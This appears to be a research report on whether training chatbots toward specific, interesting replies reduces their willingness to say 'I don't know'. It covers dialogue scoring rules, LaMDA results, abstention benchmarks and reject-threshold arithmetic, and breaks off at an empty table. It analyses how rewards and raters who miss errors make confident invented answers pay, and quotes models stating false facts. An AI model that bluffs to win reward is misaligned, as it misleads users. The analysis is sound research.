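# Whether rewarding specific and interesting answers erodes a model's willingness to abstain

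## The question and the terms it needs

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then train it further on judgements of which replies are better. In chatbot work, those judgements have long favoured specific, detailed or interesting replies over generic ones. "I don't know" is the stock example of a generic reply, but it is also the correct reply when the model lacks the answer. Training a chatbot to avoid generic replies may therefore also make it less willing to admit ignorance. Whether this happens, and how strongly, is an empirical question, but people who argue about it often mean different things by "abstaining" and "specific".

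Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 short factual questions from Google, ask for the day, month and year of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. The answer is 24 June 1896. A model that has seen the date once or never could produce any of these replies:

- "24 June 1896", which is right and exact, perhaps by luck
- "3 May 1901", which is wrong and just as exact
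- "In the 1890s", which is right but coarse
- "I think it was 9 October 1898, but I'm not certain", a hedged guess
- "I don't know"
- "I can't share personal details about individuals", a safety refusal on grounds of privacy

### What counts as abstaining

In this report, abstention means declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge or because nobody could answer the question as asked. "I don't know" is a clear case. A safety refusal means the model declines because answering could do harm, whether or not it knows the answer.

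The literature often uses the word "abstention" for different kinds of refusal. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as any refusal to answer and lists three grounds for it: a defect in the query, a gap in the model's knowledge, and a conflict with human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, by Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), gives an example of each: asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out without saying which version, asking who wrote a novel that does not exist, and requesting a tutorial on picking a front-door lock. In the models studied in that paper, the three kinds of abstention share part of their internal mechanism, so changing one may affect the others. But refusing more lock-picking requests does not in itself make a model better at noticing that it doesn't know someone's birth date.

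The narrower usage is close to that of *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which excludes refusals based on policy, safety or copyright. The benchmark covers six reasons to abstain: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the facts have changed since training, the matter is subjective, the context lacks a needed detail, or the asker's intent is unclear. One example asks for a dog's dose and gives the prescription in milligrams per kilogram, but not the dog's weight.

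Hedging means committing to an answer while signalling doubt about it. Sources differ on whether this is abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues count uncertainty and caveats as abstention, Wen and colleagues use the term "partial abstention", and the graders described below treat a hedged guess as an attempt and mark it right or wrong. The hedged "9 October 1898" would be an abstention on one benchmark and an error on another, so comparing abstention rates across benchmarks is unreliable.

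Specificity covers both how closely a reply is tied to the question and how far it narrows down the possible answers. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measures the narrowing by estimating how many possible answers fit a claim. For example, "in the 1890s" fits 3,652 dates, while "24 June 1896" fits one. A generic reply, such as "ok" or "I don't know", is one that would fit many different conversations. Interestingness is a looser notion, a rater's judgement that a reply catches attention or is unexpected, witty or insightful. Google built these ideas into two dialogue scores, SSA, which averages sensibleness and specificity, and SSI, which adds interestingness.

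### Why the words alone do not settle it

Two hypothetical models are asked the same 100 questions. One replies "I don't know" to all of them. The other says it only to the 30 it would have got wrong, and answers the rest. The first model is useless and the second is close to ideal, but their replies to those 30 questions are identical. A rater who sees one reply at a time and scores how generic it is must therefore give both models the same score on those 30.

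The opposite failure, answering without knowing, is easy to find. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper observes that bluffs tend to be specific ("September 30" where "Sometime in autumn" would have been safer), and that a model which always says "I don't know" makes no errors. So neither a low error count nor a high rate of specific replies is evidence of a good model. When a model abstains, an evaluator needs to know what it would have said had it answered.

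### How preference tuning works

Preference tuning is training a model towards replies that people, or models standing in for people, prefer. The recipe that made it standard for chatbots comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They took OpenAI's GPT-3, fine-tuned it on model replies that hired contractors had written, and then went through four steps:

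1. The model produces several replies to the same prompt.
2. A contractor ranks them.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a number, so that replies the contractors ranked higher get higher numbers.
4. The first model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring replies more probable.

The usual link between numbers and rankings is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, sets out. If two replies to a prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

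$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

so a lead of one point means winning about 73% of comparisons. Nothing in the formula refers to what the model knows. If the contractor looks up Racim's birth date, "3 May 1901" should lose to "I don't know". If the contractor does not, the invented date may well look like the better answer, and the reward model will learn that.

Training usually includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting model. Lambert shows that the ideal trained model's probability for a reply is its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reply's reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. A modest preference among raters can therefore produce a large change in behaviour. As a rough example, suppose a model is equally likely to say "I don't know" or give a specific guess, the guess earns one more point of reward,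 and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training then reduces the odds of abstaining by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, so the model abstains 12% of the time instead of 50%.

The experiments often use two variants. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps a reward but judges each reply against others sampled for the same prompt, so it does not need the extra network that PPO trains to estimate expected reward. The reward in GRPO can come from a reward model or from an automatic check that the answer is right. Lambert notes that most popular datasets for DPO-style training now take their preferences from a strong model rather than from human raters.

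### Counting answers, abstentions and errors

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, is the common benchmark for short factual questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI published it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Another language model compares each reply with the reference answer and gives one of three grades. A reply is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and contradicts none of it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if it is hedged. It is not attempted if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it.

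Under those rules, the exact right date is correct, as a hedged right guess would be, while the invented date and the hedged wrong guess are incorrect. The other three replies, "in the 1890s", "I don't know" and the privacy refusal, all count as "not attempted". The grader in *Cortex* (2026) still uses this scheme, putting admissions of ignorance, refusals and over-vague answers in a single class. A "not attempted" rate therefore only approximates abstention. The approximation is probably decent for painters' birth dates, since safety refusals must be rare there, but a model that has learned to give coarser answers will look as if it has learned to abstain.

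Small changes to the grader's instructions also matter. Under the original instructions, the grader marks a reply that lists several candidates without choosing one as incorrect if any candidate is wrong. Haas and colleagues changed the mark for such replies to "not attempted".

The three grades give two quantities. Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use two imaginary models to show why both are necessary. The table shows their pair beside a pair of real models from Haas and colleagues' results.

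| Model | Coverage | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model A | 5% | 4.95% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Imaginary model B | 80% | 72% | 8% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 16.3% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 43.7% | 46.2% |

Model A has far fewer errors and model B far more right answers, and neither fact reveals which is the better judge of its own knowledge. B might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of. In the real pair, both models from 2025, GPT-5 gave more than two and a half times as many wrong answers as Claude Opus 4. It also answered more than two and a half times as many questions, and when either model did answer, it was right about 54% of the time. An evaluator who counted errors would call GPT-5 the worse bluffer; one who looked at selective risk would call it a tie. Neither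 verdict is safe until the two are compared at the same coverage. (These scores measure memory alone. With tools such as web search switched on, Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect results.)

Zhang and colleagues also split selective risk into its causes. Let $r_0$ be the error rate when the model answers everything, and $c$ the coverage after some training or filtering. Then

$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

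where $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that changed from wrong to right, divided by the number of questions answered, and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of abstentions that fell on questions the model would have got wrong. They call the second quantity distinguishing ability. Take a model that gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and then learns to abstain on 20, of which 15 were among the 40. Its distinguishing ability is 75%, and it now makes 25 errors in 80 answers, a risk of 31%. Had it picked the 20 at random, about 8 would have been would-be errors. The error count would still have dropped, from 40 to 32, while the risk stayed at 40%.

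AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions need no such reconstruction, because abstaining is correct whatever the model knows. Its main measure is abstention recall, the share of those questions on which the model abstains. Precision, the share of abstentions that were correct, helps detect a model that abstains on every question.

### Long replies

A biography of Racim would contain dozens of claims, some true and some invented, and a single grade for the whole wouldn't show how many were true. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks such a text into short statements of one fact each and checks them against Wikipedia. The share that Wikipedia supports is the reply's factual precision. When people checked biographies this way, ChatGPT scored 58%, with about 35 facts per reply, and the older InstructGPT scored 42%, with about 26. But these averages exclude the prompts on which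 a model abstained, which were 14% for ChatGPT and 0.5% for InstructGPT. Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its score by abstaining more or saying less.

Precision, the share of a reply's claims that are supported, doesn't measure detail level, the number of supported claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) combines the two. It extracts only checkable claims, looks each up with a web search, and sets a target $K$ for the number of claims a full reply should have, based on the median for that kind of prompt. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by $K$, capped at one, and the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With $K$ at 20, a cautious reply of four claims, all supported, scores 0.33, while a reply of 30 claims with 12 unsupported scores 0.72. A bare "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a reply whose claims are all unsupported. *Only Say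 What You Know* (2026) still uses this score as its main measure, so anyone who tunes a model towards it rewards detail, even when the stated aim is factuality.

### Two meanings of erosion

"Training erodes the willingness to abstain" can mean that the model now answers at lower confidence than before, or that it has lost some of its ability to tell what it knows. The model in the earlier example abstained on 20 questions, 15 of them rightly. If it now abstains only on the 8 it is least sure of, and 7 of those are would-be errors, it is answering at lower confidence and its risk has risen from 31% to 36%. It can still tell which questions are hard, so a stricter instruction could bring the old behaviour back. If it still abstains on 20 but only 8 of them are would-be errors, its abstentions are no better than random. An instruction to be more careful will not fix that, and counting abstentions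 would not reveal the change.

The first kind is a change in the reject threshold, the probability of being right above which answering earns more than abstaining. Any scoring rule implies such a threshold, and a rule that penalizes "I don't know" lowers it. Lambert's formula for the ideal result of preference tuning implies a similar shift. If "I don't know" loses the same amount of reward on every question, the odds of abstaining shrink by the same factor on every question, and the order of the questions by those odds stays the same. In the ideal case, the second kind would require a penalty that varies between questions in an unhelpful way. For example, the penalty might be largest on obscure topics, where an invented detail is most impressive and hardest for a rater to check. Real training does not reach the ideal, so it could also blur the order by accident.

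Calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, differs from distinguishing ability. A model that is right 70% of the time when it claims 95% confidence, and 30% of the time when it claims 80%, is badly calibrated, but it is still more confident in the answers that are more likely to be right. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models to state their confidence on SimpleQA. The models consistently overstated their confidence, but their accuracy was higher when their stated confidence was higher.

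The abstention rate can fall because of either kind of erosion or because the model has learned more answers. To tell these three causes apart, an experimenter has to make the model guess on the questions it declined, before and after training, and grade the guesses.

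## What the published dialogue scores pay for "I don't know"

Anyone can work out from a scoring rule what score it gives "I don't know", a right answer and an invented one. Chatbot researchers have published a series of such rules since 2015, most of which deliberately penalize "I don't know". They had good reason to do this, because the chatbots of the time said it constantly, regardless of what they had learned.

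### Why early chatbots said it so often

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) studied neural networks trained on Twitter exchanges and film subtitles to read one line of dialogue and write the next. This training maximizes the probability the model gives to the line that actually came next. "How old are you?" has dozens of sensible answers, so each gets only a small share of the probability. "I don't know" fits almost any question and appears in 0.45% of the subtitle lines, which is a lot for one phrase, so the model learns to give it a relatively high probability nearly everywhere. The subtitle model ranked it first among replies to "How old are you?" That phrase and three other stock lines, such as "Oh my god", made up 32% of everything the model produced.

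The proposed remedy was to stop picking the most likely reply and pick the one that is likely *because of* the message. If $S$ is the message and $T$ a possible reply, the rule chooses the $T$ with the highest

$$\log p(T\mid S)-\lambda\log p(T)$$

where $p(T)$ is the probability of the reply when the model sees no message at all, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise replies that are likely whatever the input. With $\lambda$ at 1, this is the mutual information between message and reply, hence the name maximum mutual information.

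Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 2% after "How old are you?" and 0.45% without any message, and gives "Twenty-five" 0.4% and 0.002%. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the rule amounts to dividing an answer's probability after the question by the square root of its probability without any message. "I don't know" scores 0.30 and "Twenty-five" scores 0.89, so "Twenty-five" ranks higher even though it was only a fifth as likely after the question.

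Li and colleagues applied the rule only when a trained model chose its reply, not during training. The full penalty led to ungrammatical sentences, so one version penalised only the first few words. On film dialogue, that version raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the real next line, from 1.28 to 1.74, and more than tripled the variety of words. On Twitter messages, judges preferred another version of the method to the ordinary model by a small but statistically significant margin. But the judges were instructed to prefer the more specific of two replies, so the comparison couldn't have shown that people sometimes prefer a plain "I don't know".

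After the change, the model's top candidates for "How old are you?" included "Twenty-eight", "Twenty-four" and "Long". These answers are made up, but a chatbot has no age, and its earlier "I don't know" was only a stock reply. The experiment removed that reply, so it is weak evidence about models that abstain because they lack the answer.

The formula is more worrying than the experiment. Compared with plain likelihood, it shifts the log-odds of an answer against "I don't know" by $\lambda$ times the difference between $\log p(\text{"I don't know"})$ and $\log p(T)$. The first term is the same for every question, but the second falls as the answer gets rarer, so a rare answer like "3 May 1901" would gain more than a common one like "Paris". Questions with rare answers are probably also the ones a model most often gets wrong. Training a modern model on this rule might therefore make it worse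 at picking which questions to decline, as well as more willing to answer. Nobody could have tested this on the models of 2015, which had too little factual knowledge.

### Penalties aimed at dull replies

The next step was to put the dislike of dull replies into a training reward. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other and rewarded each turn. They considered "I don't know" a bad move because it brings the conversation to an end. They also drew up a list of eight dull phrases, including "I have no idea". It would be natural to assume that the reward punished a chatbot for saying them. In fact it punished a chatbot for saying something that its partner was likely to *answer* with one of them:

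$$r_1=-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{s}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s\mid a)$$

Here $a$ is the chatbot's turn, $s$ runs over the eight phrases, and $N_s$ is the number of words in $s$. This term had a weight of 0.25, avoiding repetition had 0.25, and coherence, which again used mutual information, had 0.5. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, a 2018 survey, interprets the reward the same way, treating an "evasive response" such as "I don't know" as a sign that the previous turn was too hard.

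So the 2016 reward discouraged hard questions more directly than it discouraged honest answers to them, but the rest of the set-up did bear on the answers. From 10 million opening messages, the researchers kept the 0.8 million least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about", so the chatbot practised mainly on messages that gave it little reason to say so. Their main automatic test counted how many turns a conversation lasted before either speaker produced a dull phrase or repeated itself. An honest "I don't know" ended the conversation, so a chatbot could score higher by inventing an answer. The average rose from 2.68 turns for the ordinary model to 4.48 for the one trained with the reward.

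The new model sometimes replaced the dull phrases with a question rather than an invented fact. When asked for its full name, the earlier mutual information model generated "I have no idea" and the new one generated "What's yours?" Judges found the new model's single replies hardly better overall (it won 40% of comparisons and lost 36%), but they preferred its whole conversations by 72% to 12%.

A later paper, *Deep RL with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation* (2023), does penalise the chatbot's own reply. The reward falls as the reply gets closer in meaning to those on a hand-made list of dull replies, which includes "I don't know". The paper measures closeness by the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two sentences, so saying "I'm not sure" instead would probably still lower the reward.

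In *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2022; a different Li) replaced the list with a measure of how many different messages each reply in a dataset follows. They trained a "negative teacher" on the half of the data with the highest scores, then trained a second model to match real conversations while moving away from the teacher's replies. In one of their examples of the problem, a traveller asks the way to the airport and is told "No, sorry. I don't know." This reply scores 10.69 on their measure, compared with a median of 0.92 for the training data.

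"I don't know" is a good answer from someone who was asked for directions and doesn't know the way. An honest admission of ignorance will follow many different questions, because there are many things a speaker doesn't know. The measure therefore can't separate a lazy reply from a truthful one, and the more reliably a speaker admits ignorance in those words, the lower the words will score. The judges found the trained model more informative than the ordinary one in 77% of comparisons and less informative in 4%. Still, when a user complained that a phone kept turning itself off, the ordinary model asked "What's the problem?" and the trained one said it was calling "to tell you that he is in the right desk".

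### Meena: half marks for a sensible reply

Google's dialogue scores use human judgments instead of formulas. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, built a chatbot called Meena and had crowd workers judge whether each of its replies made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. If someone says "I love tennis", then "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, while a remark about Roger Federer is both. A reply that doesn't make sense is automatically counted as not specific. The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

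To show why raters also needed to judge whether a reply was specific, the researchers invented GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot. None of GenericBot's replies counted as specific, so its SSA, the average of the two percentages, was 35%, against 51% for DialoGPT. The score ranked GenericBot below DialoGPT, as its designers intended, but it also meant that a plain "I don't know" could earn at most half marks, whether or not the chatbot had any way of knowing the answer.

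The instructions told raters to mark a reply as not making sense if anything seemed off, including if it was "factually wrong". A false reply that a rater catches therefore scores zero, which is less than "I don't know" scores. But the instructions asked raters to use common sense rather than do research, so an invented birth date for Racim loses to "I don't know" only if the rater happens to know it is wrong. The same is true of the contractors' rankings in preference tuning.

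Raters also disagreed considerably. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Averages over the 1,477 test conversations were still fairly stable, with a standard deviation of 2 points in SSA over seven repeat evaluations. Individual labels are much less reliable, which matters if a developer wants to train on them without averaging.

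Adiwardana and colleagues trained Meena only to predict the next words of social media conversations, and used SSA to evaluate it and to help choose how to sample its replies. Meena is therefore weak evidence about what training for specificity does, but its transcripts show that a model can score high on SSA and still admit ignorance. The full version reached 79% SSA. In the paper's random sample of ten conversations, it tells a user who wants a remedy for feeling unwell, "I wish I knew. Sorry I can't help." When another user wants a song recommendation, it replies, "Not off the top of my head." In a third conversation, it recommends *12 Angry Men* and *In Bruges*. When the user asks who the main characters are, it names Kristen Stewart and Ben Affleck, who are in neither film.

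An admission of ignorance can be specific. In a conversation the researchers selected, a user asks for an Oscar-nominated film, and Meena replies that it isn't too familiar with recent winners but has wanted to see *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. That should count as specific by the standard of the tennis example. The penalty applies to a bare "I don't know", so a model could in principle learn to give more detail about what it doesn't know.

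SSA is a limited measure of abstention for two reasons. First, the fixed conversations are mostly small talk about tastes, hobbies and feelings, and Adiwardana and colleagues say the conversations leave out questions like how fast a cheetah runs, so there were few factual questions to which "I don't know" would have been the right reply. Second, people scored only 69% on specificity, which they attribute partly to a "momentary lack of ideas, interest or knowledge". A developer who tries to beat the human score is therefore partly trying to remove a shortfall that came from people not knowing things.

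### LaMDA: interestingness, and training on the labels

Google did use the labels to train its next chatbot. *LaMDA* (2022) describes a family of models with up to 137 billion parameters and adds a third label for whether the reply is interesting. Only a sensible reply can count as specific, and only a specific one can count as interesting. A bare "I don't know" is not specific, so it loses two of the three labels, and its SSI, the average of the three, is at most one third.

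Google used the labels in two ways. First, it trained the model to predict them, and at each turn the model generated several candidate replies, dropped those it predicted to be unsafe and sent the user the one with the highest value of

$$3\,P(\text{sensible})+P(\text{specific})+P(\text{interesting})$$

Second, it ran the same predictors over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original training data, kept the 800,000 that scored as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and trained the model further on those. The specificity rating therefore directly shaped what the model learned from, and few plain "I don't know" answers can have passed the filter.

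The table shows the score each kind of reply to the question about Racim would get if the raters, or the predictors used in their place, were certain of their labels.

| Reply | SSA | SSI | LaMDA's ranking score (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific claim, true or false, that passes as sensible and interesting | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| A specific claim, true or false, that passes as sensible but is dull | 1 | 0.67 | 4 |
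| "I don't know", accepted as sensible | 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 |
| A claim, true or false, that does not pass as sensible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking rule is kinder to "I don't know" than SSI is, because sensibleness counts triple. A model that predicts its guess will look wrong does better to abstain. But what matters in every column is whether a claim will *pass*, which is not the same as whether it is true. (How confident a model has to be before guessing pays is a question for decision theory.)

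The instructions to LaMDA's raters, printed in the paper, support this. Raters assigning the quality labels had to use common sense, mark down anything factually wrong and choose "Does not make sense" if in doubt. The last rule offers some protection, since a cautious rater might reject a claim that sounds odd. But Google evidently did not expect common sense to catch everything, because it had a separate group of raters judge factual accuracy by checking every factual claim with a search tool.

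The paper gives an example of a false claim that common sense would hardly catch. One of its authors asked LaMDA what it thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The model's first draft praised them, said it preferred her later work and added, "did you know she was one of the artists that inspired Miró?" Gascoigne had no solo exhibition until the early 1970s, by which time Miró's active years, which the paper dates from 1918, were over. The paper doesn't report quality labels for this draft, but a rater without a reference book would probably have given it all three. The remark is very specific and likely to arouse curiosity in anyone who cares about art. It is also surprising, partly because it is untrue, and raters could call a reply interesting if it was "unexpected".

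LaMDA did not send that draft. A later stage of the same model searched for "Miró and Gascoigne" and found nothing to support the link, but it did find that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she took up sculpture. The final reply, again with "Did you know", replaced the false claim with this true and equally specific one. With a search tool, a chatbot can often be both specific and honest. The two goals conflict mostly when the search fails or there is no tool.

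### What happened to LaMDA's factual claims

Google added this search stage and a measure called groundedness because it recognised that a reply could score well on quality and still be wrong. Among replies that make claims about the outside world, groundedness is the percentage whose claims a known source supports. A companion measure, informativeness, gives those supported replies as a percentage of all replies. "I don't know" makes no claim about the outside world, so it does not affect groundedness but lowers informativeness, just as "That's a great idea" does.

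Tuning the largest model for quality and safety alone, before it had learned to search, raised its groundedness from 57.9% to 67.9%. Specificity rose from 49.8% to 77.1% and interestingness from 15.8% to 23.2%. This is the best evidence in these papers against the worry that training for specific and interesting replies makes a chatbot bluff more, because more bluffing ought to lower groundedness.

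Since the two measures differ only in what they divide by, dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that made a factual claim. Subtracting that share from one gives the share that made none. The last two columns below come from this calculation on the 784 test replies.

| Model | Groundedness | Informativeness | Replies with no factual claim | Replies with an unsupported claim |
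|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, untuned | 45.0% | 29.2% | 35% | 36% |
| 2 billion, full LaMDA | 53.0% | 41.8% | 21% | 37% |
| 8 billion, untuned | 47.1% | 29.5% | 37% | 33% |
| 8 billion, full LaMDA | 64.6% | 50.2% | 22% | 28% |
| 137 billion, untuned | 57.9% | 41.3% | 29% | 30% |
| 137 billion, quality and safety tuning | 67.9% | 50.5% | 26% | 24% |
| 137 billion, full LaMDA | 73.2% | 62.3% | 15% | 23% |

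For the largest model, tuning for quality and safety barely changed how often it made factual claims (the drop from 29% to 26% is within sampling error), while unsupported claims became rarer. The large drop in replies without claims came later, when the model learned to search and had good reason to say more. The smallest model's results are less reassuring. Its groundedness rose by 8 points, but the share of all its replies that contained an unsupported claim did not fall. It made more claims, and enough of the extra ones were supported to raise the average.

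The improvement may be partly due to Google tuning for quality and safety together, since its safety rules include one against misinformation. The instruction for quality raters to reject factual errors may also have helped. If it did, we can conclude only that rewarding specificity is fairly harmless when the same raters also punish the errors they notice.

Neither the Meena paper nor *LaMDA* reports an abstention rate. For the finished model, the rate can be no higher than about 15%, the share of replies with no factual claim, but those replies include pleasantries and opinions as well as admissions of ignorance. The fall from 29% in the untuned model could come entirely from less small talk, or it could include cases where the untuned model had rightly declined to answer.

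In one printed conversation, a user asks LaMDA when Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon, and it correctly answers that there is no evidence he ever did. Soon afterwards, the user asks what Gagarin collected in space, and LaMDA falsely answers that he brought back samples of moon rock.

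## Decision theory: when a reward makes guessing pay

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess or abstain. Which option scores higher on average depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how many points the scoring rule gives for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Researchers worked out the arithmetic decades before modern chatbots, for machines that sort inputs into categories and can decline to sort a doubtful input.

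### Chow's reject rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the rule that gives a pattern-recognition system the best balance between errors and rejections. In terms of points, say a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$. If the model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns on average

$$p-(1-p)\,c$$

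This is more than the zero for abstaining when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The right-hand side is the reject threshold. With $c$ at 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Suppose a model is 40% confident in its answer for Racim's birth date. With a penalty of 1, guessing loses 0.2 points on average, so the model should abstain. With a penalty of 0.5, guessing gains 0.1 points on average, so the model should answer, even though its confidence is the same.

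Chow's own version used costs instead of points. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state it in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the cost of rejecting. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs $\varepsilon$, it should answer when $p$ is above $1-\varepsilon$, which is the same as the points rule with $\varepsilon=1/(1+c)$.

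More generally, if a rule pays $R$ for a right answer, $A$ for an abstention and $W$ for a wrong answer, and $R$ is larger than $W$, the threshold is

$$\frac{A-W}{R-W}$$

The rewards for a correct answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know" affect the choice to guess only through the differences between them. Adding a point to every reply except "I don't know" can therefore greatly lower the confidence at which guessing scores better than abstaining, while adding a point to every reply has no effect.

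### The risk–coverage curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, split an abstaining system into a classifier, which has an answer for every input, and a selection function, which determines whether the system gives that answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used a simple selection function that gives an answer only if its confidence score reaches a threshold. Each threshold produces one level of coverage and one selective risk, and lowering the threshold traces out a curve of risk against coverage.

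For example, suppose a model is asked 100 questions in five groups of 20. Its guesses are right 90% of the time in the first group and 70%, 45%, 35% and 10% of the time in the other four, and its confidence matches those figures.

| Reject threshold | Coverage | Right answers | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 41 | 19 | 32% |
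| 0.3 | 80% | 48 | 32 | 40% |
| 0 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 16 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much errors harm the user, which the curve doesn't measure.

Geifman and El-Yaniv measured such curves for real networks that classify photographs. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, was right 93.5% of the time when it answered everything. When they set the threshold to guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, it answered 79% of the test images. With the limit at 3%, it answered 90% of them.

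For this to work, a confidence score only has to be higher for answers that are more likely to be right; it does not have to be an accurate probability. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same network: the highest probability in its output, and how steady the output stayed when they randomly switched off parts of the network. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second, because the first was much better at picking which answers to withhold.

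Plotting a model's error rate against its coverage, the share of questions it answers, separates two kinds of erosion. A model that only starts answering at lower confidence moves along its existing curve, while one whose confidence becomes a worse guide to which answers are correct makes more errors at the same coverage.

Distinguishing ability also changes along a single curve. At a threshold of 0.5, the model in the table abstains on 60 questions, 42 of which (70%) it would have got wrong. At a threshold of 0.3, it abstains on 20, 18 of which (90%) it would have got wrong. Its ranking of the questions is the same at both thresholds. A reward that discourages abstention could therefore make a model look better at recognizing what it doesn't know, only because it would get nearly all of the few questions it still declines wrong. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by comparing methods only at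 matched coverage.

A developer can set a threshold for abstaining without naming a penalty. Franc and colleagues consider three goals: minimising total loss when each rejection carries a penalty, answering as many questions as possible while keeping the selective risk below a target, and making as few errors as possible while answering at least a given share of questions. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to answer when the expected loss is below some cut-off. At exactly the cut-off, the system may have to choose at random. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow derived the best rule in 1957 both for a fixed penalty per abstention and for a cap on how often the system abstains. So a product manager who asks for a chatbot that declines no more than 5% of questions has also chosen a reject threshold, probably without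 knowing what it is.

These proofs assume that the system knows the true probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a stricter problem, in which a system learns from a limited number of correctly labelled examples and must guarantee that it never errs. The best strategy there is to answer only when every classifier that fits the examples would give the same answer, rather than when confidence passes a threshold. For some kinds of classifier and some distributions of inputs, the system can guarantee no errors only by abstaining on everything.

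### What a bonus for specificity does

The same arithmetic works for a rater who likes specific answers. The three worked examples below use made-up values. A wrong answer loses 1 point ($c=1$), a specific answer can earn a bonus of 0.4 ($b=0.4$), and a bare "I don't know" earns 0. Without the bonus, the threshold is 0.5.

**The rater pays the bonus on every specific answer, right or wrong.** A right answer now earns $1+b$ and a wrong one $b-c$, so the threshold is

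$$\frac{c-b}{1+c}=0.3$$

The model in the table would go from 8 wrong answers to 32. Once $b$ is as large as $c$, the bonus cancels the penalty, and abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing, however little the model knows. The effect comes from giving the bonus only to answers. If an abstention specific to the question earned the same bonus, the threshold would go back to 0.5.

**The rater pays the bonus only on right answers.** This seems harmless, since an invented detail earns nothing extra. But the threshold still falls, to

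$$\frac{c}{1+b+c}\approx 0.42$$

because a right answer is now a bigger prize and so justifies a longer shot. The table's model would make 19 errors instead of 8. To get the old threshold back, the developer would have to raise the penalty for errors by as much as the reward for right answers, from 1 to 1.4.

**The rater misses some errors.** Let $d$ be the probability that the rater catches a wrong answer, and suppose that an uncaught error earns as much as a right answer, including the bonus. Guessing then earns on average

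$$(1+b)-(1-p)\,d\,(1+b+c)$$

and the threshold is

$$1-\frac{1+b}{d\,(1+b+c)}$$

This is above zero only if $d$ exceeds $(1+b)/(1+b+c)$, which is about 0.58 here and would be 0.5 without the bonus. If the rater catches a smaller share of errors, guessing is the better choice on every question, even when the model has no idea.

| Share of errors caught | Threshold without the bonus | Threshold with the bonus |
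|---|---|---|
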